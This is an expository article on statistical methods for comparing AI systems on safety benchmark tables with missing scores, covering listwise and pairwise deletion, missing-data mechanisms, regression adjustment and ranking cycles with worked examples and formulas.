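# Listwise versus pairwise deletion for AI safety benchmark tables with missing scores: does using more runs help?

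## Incomplete benchmark tables and the rules for dropping scores

Listwise deletion and pairwise deletion are two rules for analysing a table with missing values. Under listwise deletion, the analyst drops every case that has a gap. Under pairwise deletion, the analyst makes each calculation from all the cases that have the values it needs, so different calculations use different cases. Both rules come from general statistics, where the table usually holds survey answers or medical records. Comparisons of AI systems on safety benchmarks involve the same choice, because few systems have a score on every test.

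A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A safety benchmark might measure how often a system refuses harmful requests or states falsehoods. Results are usually shown in a table with a row for each system and a column for each benchmark. Each cell holds the score from one run, meaning one evaluation of that system on that benchmark. Higher scores are better in all the examples below.

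Most cells are empty in benchmark tables compiled from public scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 188 systems on 316 benchmarks and found a fill rate (the share of cells that hold a score) of 7.6%. Merging near-duplicates and discarding the rows and columns with the fewest scores left 84 systems and 133 benchmarks, with only 23.3% of the cells filled. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, compiled developers' own reports for 354 system configurations on 148 benchmarks and found a fill rate of 10.3%. Tables are fuller when one organisation does the testing. Lin and Lin report a fill rate of 64.2% for the table from Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluation company, but that table covers only 14 benchmarks. Most entries in the safety columns are blank, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field,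 the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

### What an empty cell can mean

Scores are often missing because nobody ran the evaluation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that a set of evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) calls running every system on every question of every benchmark prohibitively expensive. In 2023, *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* already described whole-task scores as increasingly often missing, because some systems cost too much to run and some benchmarks need too much computation. Developers also often report newer systems on different benchmarks from older ones.

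In other cases the developer has the score but has not published it. Stanford HAI notes that leading developers run internal evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) but rarely disclose benchmark results that outsiders could compare.

A score may also be missing because the benchmark does not apply to the system. A fairness metric designed for a hiring tool may make no sense for a system that helps with clinical diagnosis. In that case, no statistical method can recover the score because none exists. The analyst has to limit the comparison to benchmarks that make sense for both systems.

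All of these look the same in a published table, usually a dash or a blank.

### More filled cells and more repeats

"More runs" can mean running a system on a benchmark it has not yet been tested on, which fills an empty cell, or running it again on the same benchmark and averaging the results, which makes an existing cell more precise. Only the first kind affects the choice between deletion rules.

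Repeated runs help because most systems generate text with some randomness, so the same question can get a different answer each time. The effect on a benchmark score is usually small. The technical report on *Jais 3* (2026), a family of Arabic-centric systems, gives results from three runs of each system on each benchmark, with only the random seed changed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. Scores on the noisiest benchmark, which had only 100 questions, had an average standard deviation of 3.1 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos put the usual shift between runs at 1 to 3 points, and note that changing the evaluation software can move a score by more than 5 points.

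There is also a limit to what repetition can do, and Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured it. They gave 16 systems 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. If a benchmark has N problems and the evaluator runs each one R times, the variance of the score is

Var = (σ² + w/R) / N

where σ² is the variance of the system's success rate from problem to problem, and w is the average variance of a single attempt around the success rate for its problem. Raising R shrinks w/R and leaves σ² alone. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median system and by 23% for the most erratic one. Those figures come from one benchmark at a low randomness setting, and a higher setting would leave more for repetition to remove. But σ² would still be there, because it reflects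 which problems happened to be in the test.

The same thing happens with benchmarks as with problems. If a system has scores only on easy benchmarks, running them ten more times gives a very precise average, but only over easy benchmarks.

### Two questions, two kinds of case

Deletion rules keep or drop cases, and what counts as a case depends on what the analyst wants to know.

To find which of two systems scores higher on average, an analyst compares their rows in the table column by column. Each benchmark is a case, and a benchmark with a score for only one system is an incomplete case.

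Suppose an analyst wants to know how a safety score relates to other scores, for example whether systems that do well on a reasoning test also resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a system's safeguards). The analyst regresses the jailbreak column on other columns, with each system as a case. A case is incomplete if the system lacks the jailbreak score or any of the predictor scores.

So the same empty cell leaves a different unit incomplete in each analysis. The relevant correlation also differs. When comparing two systems, it is the correlation between their scores across benchmarks. If that correlation is high, a benchmark that is hard for one system is hard for the other, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of the effect of difficulty. In regression, it is the correlation between two benchmarks' scores across systems, which is high when the systems that lead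 on one benchmark also lead on the other.

The correlation between systems can be high while the correlation between benchmarks is near zero. If every system scores about 90 on one benchmark, 60 on another and 30 on a third, and the small differences between systems follow no pattern, any two systems correlate almost perfectly across the benchmarks because the same tests are hard for all of them. Any two benchmarks, however, hardly correlate across the systems. An analyst therefore can't use a figure for one correlation in place of the other.

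Both are probably substantial in the public record. Zeng and Papailiopoulos took complete blocks from their table, subtracted each benchmark's average to remove shared difficulty, and found that two underlying factors accounted for more than 90% of the remaining variation in every block. This result concerns correlation across systems, and it is weak evidence about safety benchmarks because most of their scores come from mathematics, coding, agentic and knowledge tests.

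### The deletion rules

Listwise deletion, or complete-case analysis, drops every case that lacks any of the scores the analysis uses. It is the default in many statistical packages, including SPSS, SAS and Stata, according to *Ad-hoc solutions*, a section of Stef van Buuren's textbook on missing data. In a comparison of systems, it keeps only the shared benchmarks, those on which every system being compared has a score. Adding a system to the comparison can shrink this set, so two listwise analyses of the same table may rest on quite different evidence.

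Listwise deletion can remove most of the systems in a table. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table of 84 systems and 133 benchmarks, an analyst who wants four benchmarks with no missing scores can keep 42 systems. With seven benchmarks the number falls to 11, and with thirteen to 6.

Pairwise deletion computes each covariance, or each two-way comparison, from all the cases where both scores exist. Suppose an analyst wants to regress a jailbreak score on a reasoning score and a coding score. 40 systems have the jailbreak and reasoning scores, 30 have jailbreak and coding, 25 have reasoning and coding, and only 12 have all three. Listwise deletion fits the regression to the 12, whereas pairwise deletion computes the three covariances from 40, 30 and 25 systems and uses them to fit the regression. Because these covariances come from different sets of systems, they can form a covariance matrix that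 no complete table could produce.

Pairwise deletion can likewise produce inconsistent comparisons between systems. If A beats B on the only benchmark they share, B beats C on another, and C beats A on a third, the results form a cycle and cannot rank the three systems. Pairwise deletion also cannot compare two systems that have no benchmark in common. Helm and colleagues found that this is true of 59% of system pairs in Every Eval Ever, a community store of results for 165 systems on 36 benchmarks.

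The available-case average is simpler still, which is a system's mean over all the benchmarks it has scores on. For benchmark tables, it is better to treat this average separately from pairwise deletion, although textbooks usually group them because both use every available value. A pairwise comparison of two systems uses the same benchmarks for both, while available-case averages may compare one system's scores on easy benchmarks with another's on hard ones. With only two systems, listwise and pairwise deletion keep the same shared benchmarks, so the choice is between using those and using available-case averages.

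### A worked table

This example has five benchmarks, ordered from easiest to hardest. System A has scores on all five. System B would score 5 points below A on every benchmark, but has scores on only the first three. System C would score 2 points below A on each, but has scores on only the first, second and fourth. Parentheses mark the missing scores.

| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | True average | Available-case average | Average on shared benchmarks (1 and 2) |
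|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 92.5 |
| C | 93 | 88 | (78) | 58 | (48) | 73.0 | 79.7 | 90.5 |
| B | 90 | 85 | 75 | (55) | (45) | 70.0 | 83.3 | 87.5 |

The available-case averages rank B first and A last, the reverse of the true order. The averages over the shared benchmarks use only six of the eleven available scores, but they give the true order and gaps of 2 and 3 points.

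The error arises because B and C were scored on easier sets of benchmarks. A averages 88.3 on B's three benchmarks, which is 13.3 points above its average on all five. B therefore gains 13.3 points from its easier set, loses 5 for being the weaker system, and ends up 8.3 ahead of A. C gains 6.7 points in the same way and ends up 4.7 ahead of A. Repeating the eleven existing runs would not change either gain. Pairwise deletion also handles this table correctly, putting A ahead of B by 5 points on three benchmarks, A ahead of C by 2 on three, and C ahead of B by 3 on two.

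*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reports the same failure in controlled simulations. When systems have scores only on sparse subsets that lean towards easy or hard items, simple averages can rank them wrongly. The rankings get worse as the product of the fraction of scores missing and the gap in difficulty between items grows. On this account, either one alone does no harm, so missing scores don't favour any system when the benchmarks are equally hard.

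The example favours the shared benchmarks, though, because the gap between any two systems is the same on every test. Each score can be written as the sum of the system's overall level, the benchmark's difficulty and a residual, and here every residual is zero. Real systems do better on some tests, and worse on others, than their overall level predicts. Suppose B is unusually good at the two hardest tests and would score 80 and 70 there. Its true average is then 80, well above A's 75, but the shared benchmarks still show A ahead by 5 points. The available-case averages now correctly rank B above A, but only by luck, since they also contain no information about B's strength on the hard tests. They still wrongly rank C above A.

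### Why the cells are empty

Whether either rule can be trusted depends heavily on why scores are missing. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) reports that the popular practice before 1976 was to assume that gaps were totally random. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes missing data, and the standard classification into three mechanisms grew out of that paper. To state the classification, let Y be the full table, including the missing scores, and let M be the pattern of filled and empty cells.

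Scores are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the pattern of missing scores, M, is independent of all the scores, Y, both observed and missing, so P(M | Y) = P(M). For example, an evaluator who can complete only 60 of 100 planned runs and picks the 60 at random produces an MCAR table.

Scores lost by accident are often treated as MCAR, which is only sometimes correct. In the programming study by Zhou and colleagues, one system returned no response to any of the five requests for one problem under one of the prompts. The researchers then dropped that problem for all 16 systems, a small listwise deletion in which problems are the cases. This changed no system's pass rate by more than 0.72 percentage points. The loss looks like a random batch job failure, but it is hard to rule out a link to the problem itself, because the problem was one of the hard ones and all five requests failed together.

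Scores are missing at random (MAR) when the pattern of gaps depends only on values the analyst can see. Formally, the probability of a pattern m is the same for any two full tables that agree on every cell m leaves filled. The name is misleading because the gaps may be systematic. Suppose an evaluator gives every system a screening test, publishes all the results, and runs a jailbreak benchmark only on systems that score above 70. The jailbreak column then has gaps only for systems that scored 70 or below, so the published screening scores fully determine where the gaps are.

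Recorded facts such as release date can also explain which scores are missing. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe "structured missingness", in which popular systems on popular benchmarks are over-represented. If a system's release date and popularity explain its gaps, and the analysis includes both, the scores are MAR. An analyst who leaves them out can no longer assume this.

Scores are missing not at random (MNAR) when which scores are missing depends on the unseen values, even after accounting for the observed scores. For example, a developer might run a jailbreak benchmark, see a poor result and leave it out of the report. The missing score is also MNAR if the developer skips the benchmark because private trials suggest a low score. A score that goes unpublished because a file was lost can be MCAR, so knowing whether someone ran the evaluation is not enough to identify the mechanism.

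Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that Rubin's original 1976 paper never mentions MCAR. Rubin instead described observed data as "observed at random", a condition that together with MAR gives a form of MCAR. Seaman and colleagues also found that Rubin's MAR concerns only the pattern of gaps that occurred, while most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. The stricter definition is the relevant one for bias and standard errors, because these describe how a method behaves across all the tables that could have occurred.

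The distinction between MCAR and MAR matters because methods rely on different assumptions. Rubin showed that likelihood and Bayesian methods can ignore the cause of missing scores under MAR, provided that the parameters governing which scores are missing are distinct from those governing the scores themselves. *Ad-hoc solutions* gives general guarantees for listwise and pairwise deletion only under MCAR, with some exceptions for regression.

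The table alone can't show which mechanism produced its blanks. MAR in Rubin's sense is untestable because a test would need the missing scores. In the worked example, B's two blanks could come from a lottery, from an evaluator who runs the hardest tests only on systems that score above 92 on the first benchmark, which B did not, or from a developer who saw a 55 and a 45 and withheld them. The visible scores are the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires outside knowledge of how the evaluator or developer decides what to run and publish.

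## Theory: comparing two systems' average scores

When scores are missing completely at random, comparing two systems on their shared benchmarks and comparing their available-case averages are both unbiased, so an analyst can choose between the methods on precision alone. Which is more precise depends mainly on the correlation between the two systems' scores across benchmarks.

### The one-half threshold

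Suppose benchmarks are independent draws from a large population of possible tests, and the analyst wants the gap between two systems' averages over that population. System A has runs on n benchmarks, and system B has runs on a random m of them. Each system's scores have variance s² across benchmarks, and the two systems' scores have correlation r. Let Ā(n) be A's average over all n benchmarks and Ā(m) its average over the m shared ones, and let B̄(m) be B's average over those same m.

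The estimate from the shared benchmarks is Ā(m) − B̄(m). On any one benchmark, A's score minus B's has variance s² + s² − 2rs², which is 2s²(1 − r). Averaging over m benchmarks divides this by m:

Var(shared) = 2s²(1 − r)/m

The available-case estimate is Ā(n) − B̄(m). The two averages have variances s²/n and s²/m, and their covariance comes only from the m benchmarks that both systems have. Each of these contributes rs², and the weights 1/n and 1/m turn the total, mrs², into rs²/n. So

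Var(available-case) = s²/n + s²/m − 2rs²/n

Subtracting the first variance from the second gives

Var(available-case) − Var(shared) = s²(2r − 1)(1/m − 1/n)

The last bracket is positive because m is smaller than n, so the sign depends on 2r − 1. Averaging in A's extra runs makes the comparison more precise if r is below one half and less precise if r is above it. The numbers of runs affect only the size of this change.

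With n = 40, m = 10, s = 10 and r = 0.9, the standard error is 1.41 points on the shared benchmarks and 2.83 with available-case averages, so discarding 30 of A's 40 runs halves the standard error. At r = 0.2, the standard errors are 4.00 and 3.39, so the extra runs help. At r = 0.9, running A on more benchmarks would make the available-case comparison less precise, because its standard error rises towards 3.16 as n grows.

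If we split each score into level, difficulty and residual, as before, and the residuals are unrelated between systems, r is the share of the variance that comes from difficulty. At r = 0.9, benchmarks differ far more in difficulty than systems do in their particular strengths, so B's ten benchmarks may well be harder or easier on average than A's forty. Below the threshold of one half, difficulty varies less than the residuals do, and the mismatch adds less error than the extra runs remove.

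If an analyst knew each benchmark's difficulty exactly from many other systems' scores, they could subtract it from the scores before averaging. Only the residuals would remain, and the available-case standard error in the r = 0.9 example would fall to 1.12.

### Regression adjustment

A's extra runs also carry information about whether the shared benchmarks are typical. Suppose A averages 70 over all 40 benchmarks but 74 on the ten it shares with B, and B averages 71 on those ten. The shared ten look easier than the rest, so B's 71 is probably flattering. A regression adjustment corrects it:

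adjusted B = B̄(m) + β[Ā(n) − Ā(m)]

Here β is the slope from regressing B's scores on A's, which equals r when both systems have the same variance. With r = 0.9, B's average drops by 3.6 points to 67.4, and A leads by 2.6. A leads by 3 on the shared benchmarks alone, while B leads by 1 on the available-case averages.

For normally distributed scores, this is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the one that makes the observed scores most probable. It has a closed form because B's benchmarks are a subset of A's. *Efficient ML Estimation of the Multivariate Normal Distribution from Incomplete Data* (1999) traces the closed form for nested patterns like this one to a 1957 paper by T. W. Anderson. Little (1974) also singled out Anderson's paper in a doctoral thesis on missing data.

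Setting β to 0 in the adjustment gives the available-case estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the shared-benchmark estimate. For any fixed β, the variance of the estimated gap is

s²[(1 − r²)/m + (1 − r)²/n] + s²(β − r)²(1/m − 1/n)

The second term is zero at β = r, which leaves the large-sample variance of the regression adjustment. This also explains the one-half threshold. Available-case averages use a slope of 0 and shared benchmarks use a slope of 1, so the better of the two is the one whose slope is closer to r.

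The formula also shows that A's extra runs can lower the variance by at most s²(1 − r)²(1/m − 1/n), which is the reduction from using the regression adjustment instead of only the shared benchmarks. This reduction is never negative, so in large samples extra runs cannot hurt if the analyst weights them correctly. But at r = 0.9, (1 − r)² is only 0.01, so the gain is tiny.

The standard errors below are for n = 40, m = 10 and s = 10.

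| r | Shared benchmarks | Available-case averages | Regression, slope known | Regression, slope estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.00 | 3.39 | 3.35 | 3.50 |
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| 0.7 | 2.45 | 3.00 | 2.31 | 2.42 |
| 0.9 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 1.39 | 1.46 |

The last column matters in practice because an analyst has to estimate the slope from the m shared benchmarks. With normal scores, estimating the slope multiplies the (1 − r²)/m term by 1 + (1 − m/n)/(m − 3), which is about 1.11 here. This makes the regression adjustment slightly worse than using only the shared benchmarks at r = 0.9, and slightly worse than using the available-case averages at r = 0.2. At r = 0.9, the adjustment is better than using only the shared benchmarks only when there are more than 22 of them. Few pairs of systems share that many safety benchmarks, so the plain shared comparison is hard to improve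 on for closely correlated systems.

A's extra runs improve the estimate of B's average much more than the estimate of the gap. In the r = 0.9 example, the adjustment (with a known slope) cuts the standard error of B's average from 3.16 to 1.98. An analyst who needs to know whether B clears a fixed safety threshold therefore has more reason to use A's extra runs than one who only wants to know which system is ahead.

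Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, used the same adjustment when human labels were missing. They compared systems by how often people preferred one system's answer to the other's. An automatic judge labelled every comparison and people labelled a random subset, so the judge's labels correspond to A's scores and the human labels to B's. When the judge's overall average is known, the adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between human and automatic labels. It saved up to 12.2% of the human labels with an off-the-shelf judge and up to 24.8% with one fine-tuned for the task, which correspond to correlations of about 0.35 and 0.50. Estimating the slope from the human-labelled subset introduces a bias, but they found it negligible.

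### Unequal spread and gaps on both sides

Comparing the correlation r with one half assumes that both systems' scores have the same standard deviation. If they don't, the analyst should instead compare one half with the slope, which is r multiplied by B's standard deviation and divided by A's. Suppose A's scores have a standard deviation of 20 and B's only 10, because B does uniformly well. A correlation of 0.8 then gives a slope of 0.4. With 40 and 10 runs as before, the available-case averages have a smaller standard error than listwise deletion (3.46 against 4.24), despite the high correlation.

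The threshold also assumes that only B has gaps. In most public tables, each system has scores on some benchmarks where the other has none. *Confidence intervals construction for difference of two means with incomplete correlated data* (Li, Tang and Yi, 2016) gives the variances for this pattern, which also arises in medical trials. In one of the paper's examples, seven patients had lung measurements under both doses of a drug, nine under the lower dose only and eight under the higher dose only.

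If each system has N runs, m of them on shared benchmarks, available-case averages give a smaller standard error than the shared benchmarks whenever r is below 1/(1 + m/N). This threshold is always above one half, and it is 0.8 with 40 runs each and ten shared benchmarks. In that case, at r = 0.7, the standard error is 2.45 for the shared benchmarks and 2.03 for the available-case averages, the reverse of the ranking in the table above. Using only shared benchmarks discards 60 runs, and averaging over 40 benchmarks per system reduces the noise enough to outweigh the mismatch between the two sets of benchmarks.

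Maximum likelihood has an even lower standard error, 1.78, when the variances and correlation are known. When they are unknown and both systems have missing scores, the estimate has no closed form, so software has to find it iteratively. Li and colleagues also simulated confidence intervals for small and moderate samples. Several intervals based on the bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on many resampled copies of the data, covered the true difference between the averages about as often as they should. The narrowest of these used the maximum-likelihood estimates.

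### Paired comparison on the same questions

The shared-benchmark estimate is a paired comparison, and most of the research on paired comparison of AI systems concerns questions within one benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as draws from an unseen larger population of questions. If two systems answer the same n questions, the variance of the difference in their averages is

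[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)]/n

An unpaired analysis leaves out the covariance between the two systems' scores. With equal variances and a correlation r of 0.5, pairing therefore halves the variance of the estimated difference. Miller calls this reduction "free", which is true when both systems have answered every question. In a table with gaps, however, pairing discards the runs that have no partner, so it lowers the variance only if r is above a threshold.

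The correlation between two systems' scores on individual questions is often close to that threshold. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of systems and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two systems is about the same as the variance of one system's score. Setting 2s²(1 − r) equal to s² gives r = 0.5. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six small open systems on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The standard error was 0.0128 paired and about 0.016 unpaired, which implies a correlation of only about 0.35.

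These correlations are low partly because each score records a single right or wrong answer, so much of its variation is chance. Averaging repeated answers reduces that noise and raises r. For typical pairs of systems on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives a standard error of 4 points with averaging alone and 1 to 2 points with averaging and pairing. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.75 to 0.94. Repeated runs can therefore make shared benchmarks the better choice.

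A benchmark score averages over many questions, so little of this chance variation remains in it. But we can't assume the figures above apply to whole safety benchmarks, because Wang's data come entirely from tests of correctness, and the correlation across benchmarks also depends on how much the benchmarks differ in difficulty.

Mandujano Reyes extends pairing to three or more systems with a single statistical model that has an effect for each system and one for each question. The treatment of the question effects determines whether the model uses unmatched runs. If each question has its own fixed effect, a question that only A answered doesn't affect the estimated gap, and with two systems the model gives the same estimate as comparing them on shared questions alone. If the question effects are random draws from a common distribution, the model can also use the unmatched answers. For two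 systems with equal variances, it then gives the regression-adjusted estimate. The analyst has the same choice when the model uses benchmarks instead of questions.

Better weighting can't make every ranking reliable. Of the 15 pairs in the MMLU-Pro comparison, five differed significantly when tested individually, but only three did after correcting for the 15 tests. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these comparisons, reports that a third of the gaps between neighbours on one public leaderboard are not statistically significant after a similar correction.

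### Cycles among three systems

Pairwise deletion can produce cycles because each pair of systems may share a different set of benchmarks. On a common set, the gaps add up, so if A leads B by 6 and B leads C by 5, A must lead C by 11. In the table below, each pair shares exactly one benchmark.

| System | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | – | 60 |
| B | 70 | 85 | – |
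| C | – | 80 | 61 |

A beats B by 6 points, B beats C by 5 and C beats A by 1, so no ranking agrees with all three results. The available-case averages rank B first with 77.5, C second with 70.5 and A third with 68, but mostly because benchmark 2 is easy and A has no score on it.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, studied this problem with film ratings, where most viewers have rated only a few films. Their method gives each item one overall level, choosing the levels to minimise the squared errors between their differences and the observed pairwise gaps. It weights each pair by the number of raters the two items share, which for benchmark tables would be the number of shared benchmarks. In the example, the method puts A 2 points above B and B 1 point above C, even though C narrowly beats A in their pairwise comparison.

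The leftover inconsistency indicates how far to trust the ranking. The three gaps around the loop should add up to zero, but they add up to 12 points. With s = 10 and r = 0.9, a gap measured on one benchmark has a standard error of 4.5 points and the sum of three has a standard error of 7.7, so a total of 12 could easily be chance. A total that stayed large with many benchmarks per pair would suggest that the systems have different strengths and that no single ranking describes them. Jiang and colleagues show that checking every trio can miss an inconsistency in a longer loop when some pairs have no comparison.

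*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* avoids cycles by working with ranks. If A beats B on a task that C never ran, three complete orders are possible, and A is above C in two of them. The method therefore gives A a two-thirds chance of beating C on that task, and ranks systems by the sum of these chances over all tasks. This always produces a single ranking, but it assumes that an untested system is equally likely to finish anywhere.

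Filling in every missing score would prevent cycles among averages, but not among majority votes. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) used complete data and had three measures, such as accuracy, running time and output length, each vote for the better system. For 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, another knowledge test, at least one choice of three measures produced a cycle.

### Which average the comparison estimates

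The formulas so far are for the gap over a wider population of tests, but an analyst may care only about a fixed suite. A release policy might depend on which system does better on 40 named benchmarks. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the broader universe of similar questions. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, two systems may differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

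If the goal is to compare the systems on the 40 named benchmarks and A has run them all, A's average has no sampling error, apart from noise between runs. Only B's 30 missing scores are uncertain. All three variances then fall by the same amount, 2s²(1 − r)/n, so the threshold for r stays at one half. At r = 0.9, the standard errors are 1.22 with only the shared benchmarks, 2.74 with available-case averages and 1.19 with regression and a known slope.

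An even narrower target is the gap in average scores on the shared subset alone. Both systems have every score in it, so the observed gap is exact apart from run-to-run noise. However, it describes only that subset, which can change whenever another system joins the comparison.

Wang argues that a fixed set of questions is the right target only in special cases, such as a driving test with published questions, because evaluators usually care about the underlying ability. Most safety claims also extend beyond the questions tested. For example, a developer who calls a system hard to jailbreak means that it resists jailbreak prompts in general, not just those in three benchmarks.

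But safety benchmarks aren't a random sample from a population, and many are closely related. Two jailbreak benchmarks that reuse the same prompts provide less information than two independent ones. Miller measured the effect of such clustering on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. An analyst can group related benchmarks in the same way, and can expect larger standard errors than the formulas above give.

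The target also fixes how much each kind of test should count. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) simulated systems that had far more runs on some benchmarks than on others, with a target that weighted four benchmarks equally. Reweighting the scores to match the target cut the average error from 0.0184 to 0.0128. Reweighting works only if every system has some runs on each kind of test the target counts. If a target gives half its weight to bias tests and B has no runs on any of them, Huang would label the comparison "unsupported". The analyst then has to narrow the target or use a statistical model to predict B's missing scores, with no runs to check the predictions against.

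## Theory: regression across systems when some scores are missing

In a regression across systems, each case is a system, not a benchmark. When scores are missing completely at random, listwise and pairwise deletion both approach the right coefficients as the number of systems grows. The better rule is again the one that gives more precise estimates, but this now depends on more than a single correlation. It also depends on which columns have gaps and how strongly each predictor affects the outcome.

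Suppose the outcome is an agent-safety score, which measures how often a system refuses harmful tasks that involve using software tools. One evaluator has run this benchmark on all 100 systems in a table. The predictors are a reasoning score, which all 100 systems have, and a jailbreak score, which only 50 have. The regression is

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε

where y is the agent-safety score, x₁ the reasoning score and x₂ the jailbreak score. The coefficient β₁ is the change in y that goes with one more unit of reasoning at a fixed jailbreak score, β₂ is the reverse, and ε is an error with variance σ². The intercept plays no part in what follows.

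### The two estimators

Let S_x be the matrix of variances and covariances among the predictors, and let S_xy be the list of their covariances with the outcome. In a complete table, ordinary least squares gives

β̂ = S_x⁻¹ S_xy

With one predictor, this is the covariance of predictor and outcome divided by the predictor's variance. With two or more, inverting S_x separates the effects of correlated predictors.

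Listwise deletion applies the formula only to the systems with no missing scores, here the 50 with a jailbreak score. Pairwise deletion first computes each entry of the matrix from all the systems that have the scores needed for that entry, then applies the formula. The variance of the reasoning scores and their covariance with the outcome therefore come from all 100 systems, while every entry that involves the jailbreak score comes from 50.

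Software packages differ in how they fill the matrix. Wolfe, Behrman and Flesher (1979), in *A Monte Carlo Study of Alternative Approaches*, describe several versions. One computes each correlation using only the systems that have both scores. Another computes the covariance from those systems but uses every available score for the two variances. The results below are for the second version, which Xu, Chen and Li (2020) analysed in *The More Data, the Better?*.

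Pairwise deletion can also produce an estimate where listwise deletion cannot. It needs only some systems with scores on both benchmarks in each pair, whereas listwise deletion needs more systems with no missing scores than there are coefficients. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, for example, listwise deletion with thirteen benchmarks leaves six systems, which are too few to fit twelve predictors.

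### Precision in large samples

Let n be the number of systems in the table and q the share of them that are complete. Under MCAR, Xu and colleagues give these large-sample distributions:

Listwise: √n(β̂ − β) → N(0, ΔΦΔᵀ/q)

Pairwise: √n(β̂ − β) → N(0, Δ(Φ∘Q)Δᵀ)

The matrix Φ holds the variances and covariances of the errors in S_x and S_xy for a complete table, and Δ converts those errors into errors in the coefficients. The symbol ∘ means multiplying matrices entry by entry. The pairwise result comes from Van Praag, Dijkstra and Van Velzen (1985), *Least-Squares Theory Based on General Distributional Assumptions*.

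Q describes how much the sets of systems used to estimate different covariances overlap. The entry for two covariances is the share of systems that have all the scores used in either one, divided by the product of the shares that have the scores for each. When the two covariances are the same, the entry is one over the share of systems that have the scores for it. Listwise deletion multiplies every entry of Φ by the same factor, 1/q.

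In the earlier example of a regression with gaps in every column, 40 systems had jailbreak and reasoning scores, 30 had jailbreak and coding scores, and 12 had all three. Pairwise deletion estimates the covariance of jailbreak scores with reasoning scores, and with coding scores, more precisely than listwise deletion, which uses only the 12 systems. But the two pairwise estimates have only those 12 systems in common, so the correlation between their errors falls to 12/√(40 × 30), or about 35%, of its value under listwise deletion.

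That correlation is useful because least squares relies on errors cancelling. If the systems with complete scores happen to be unusually spread out in reasoning, the variance of the reasoning scores and their covariance with the outcome both go up, and dividing the covariance by the variance removes most of this chance error. Pairwise deletion makes the errors in the separate entries smaller, but they cancel less. The coefficients can become more or less precise, depending on which effect is larger.

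### Consistency and small-sample bias

Both estimators are consistent under MCAR, because every entry of either matrix converges to its true value and the coefficients therefore do too. Wolfe and colleagues credit Glasser (1964) with the proof for pairwise deletion. Glasser's variance formula was wrong because it left out the true coefficients. Haitovsky corrected it in 1968 and also argued that the pairwise estimator is biased in finite samples when different entries are computed from different numbers of systems.

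The two claims are compatible, since a bias that shrinks to zero as systems accumulate doesn't prevent consistency. In the agent-safety example, the outcome's covariance with reasoning includes the effect of jailbreak resistance across all 100 systems, but the correction for that effect comes from only 50. The mismatch enters both the top and the bottom of a ratio, and its effects do not average out exactly. For normally distributed predictors with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the bias in the reasoning coefficient is approximately

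−2ρβ₂(1/m − 1/N)/(1 − ρ²)²

where m is the 50 systems with jailbreak scores and N is all 100. If ρ and β₂ are both 0.5, the bias is about −0.009. With σ² = 0.5, the coefficient's standard error is 0.12, so the bias hardly matters. Doubling both numbers of systems would halve the bias but cut the standard error by only 29%. The bias becomes more serious when the predictors are closely correlated, because the last term in the formula grows quickly.

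### When a predictor has gaps

Pairwise deletion can help with the reasoning coefficient, because reasoning is the better-covered predictor. For normal scores and a jailbreak score with variance 1, the results of Xu and colleagues reduce to a simple condition. Pairwise deletion has the smaller large-sample variance when

β₂²(1 + ρ²) < σ²(1 − 2ρ²)

If the predictors are uncorrelated, this becomes β₂² < σ², so pairwise deletion does better only if the jailbreak score explains less of the variance in the outcome than the error does. If several sparse predictors are missing for the same systems, and all the predictors are uncorrelated, pairwise deletion does better only if the sparse predictors together explain less of the variance than the error does.

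If the correlation is above about 0.71 in size, 1 − 2ρ² is negative and pairwise deletion cannot beat listwise deletion, however weak the jailbreak score's effect is. Below 0.71, pairwise deletion is better only if the variance β₂² is under a limit that falls quickly as the correlation strengthens, from 40% of the error variance at a correlation of 0.5 to 21% at 0.6.

For estimating the jailbreak coefficient, listwise deletion is never worse than pairwise deletion in large samples. Xu and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the predictor of interest has scores on only a subset of the systems that have the other predictors. The two methods perform equally well only if that predictor is uncorrelated with the others. The 50 systems without a jailbreak score provide information about how reasoning relates to agent safety, but pairwise deletion combines this with a covariance between reasoning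 and jailbreak scores from a different set of systems.

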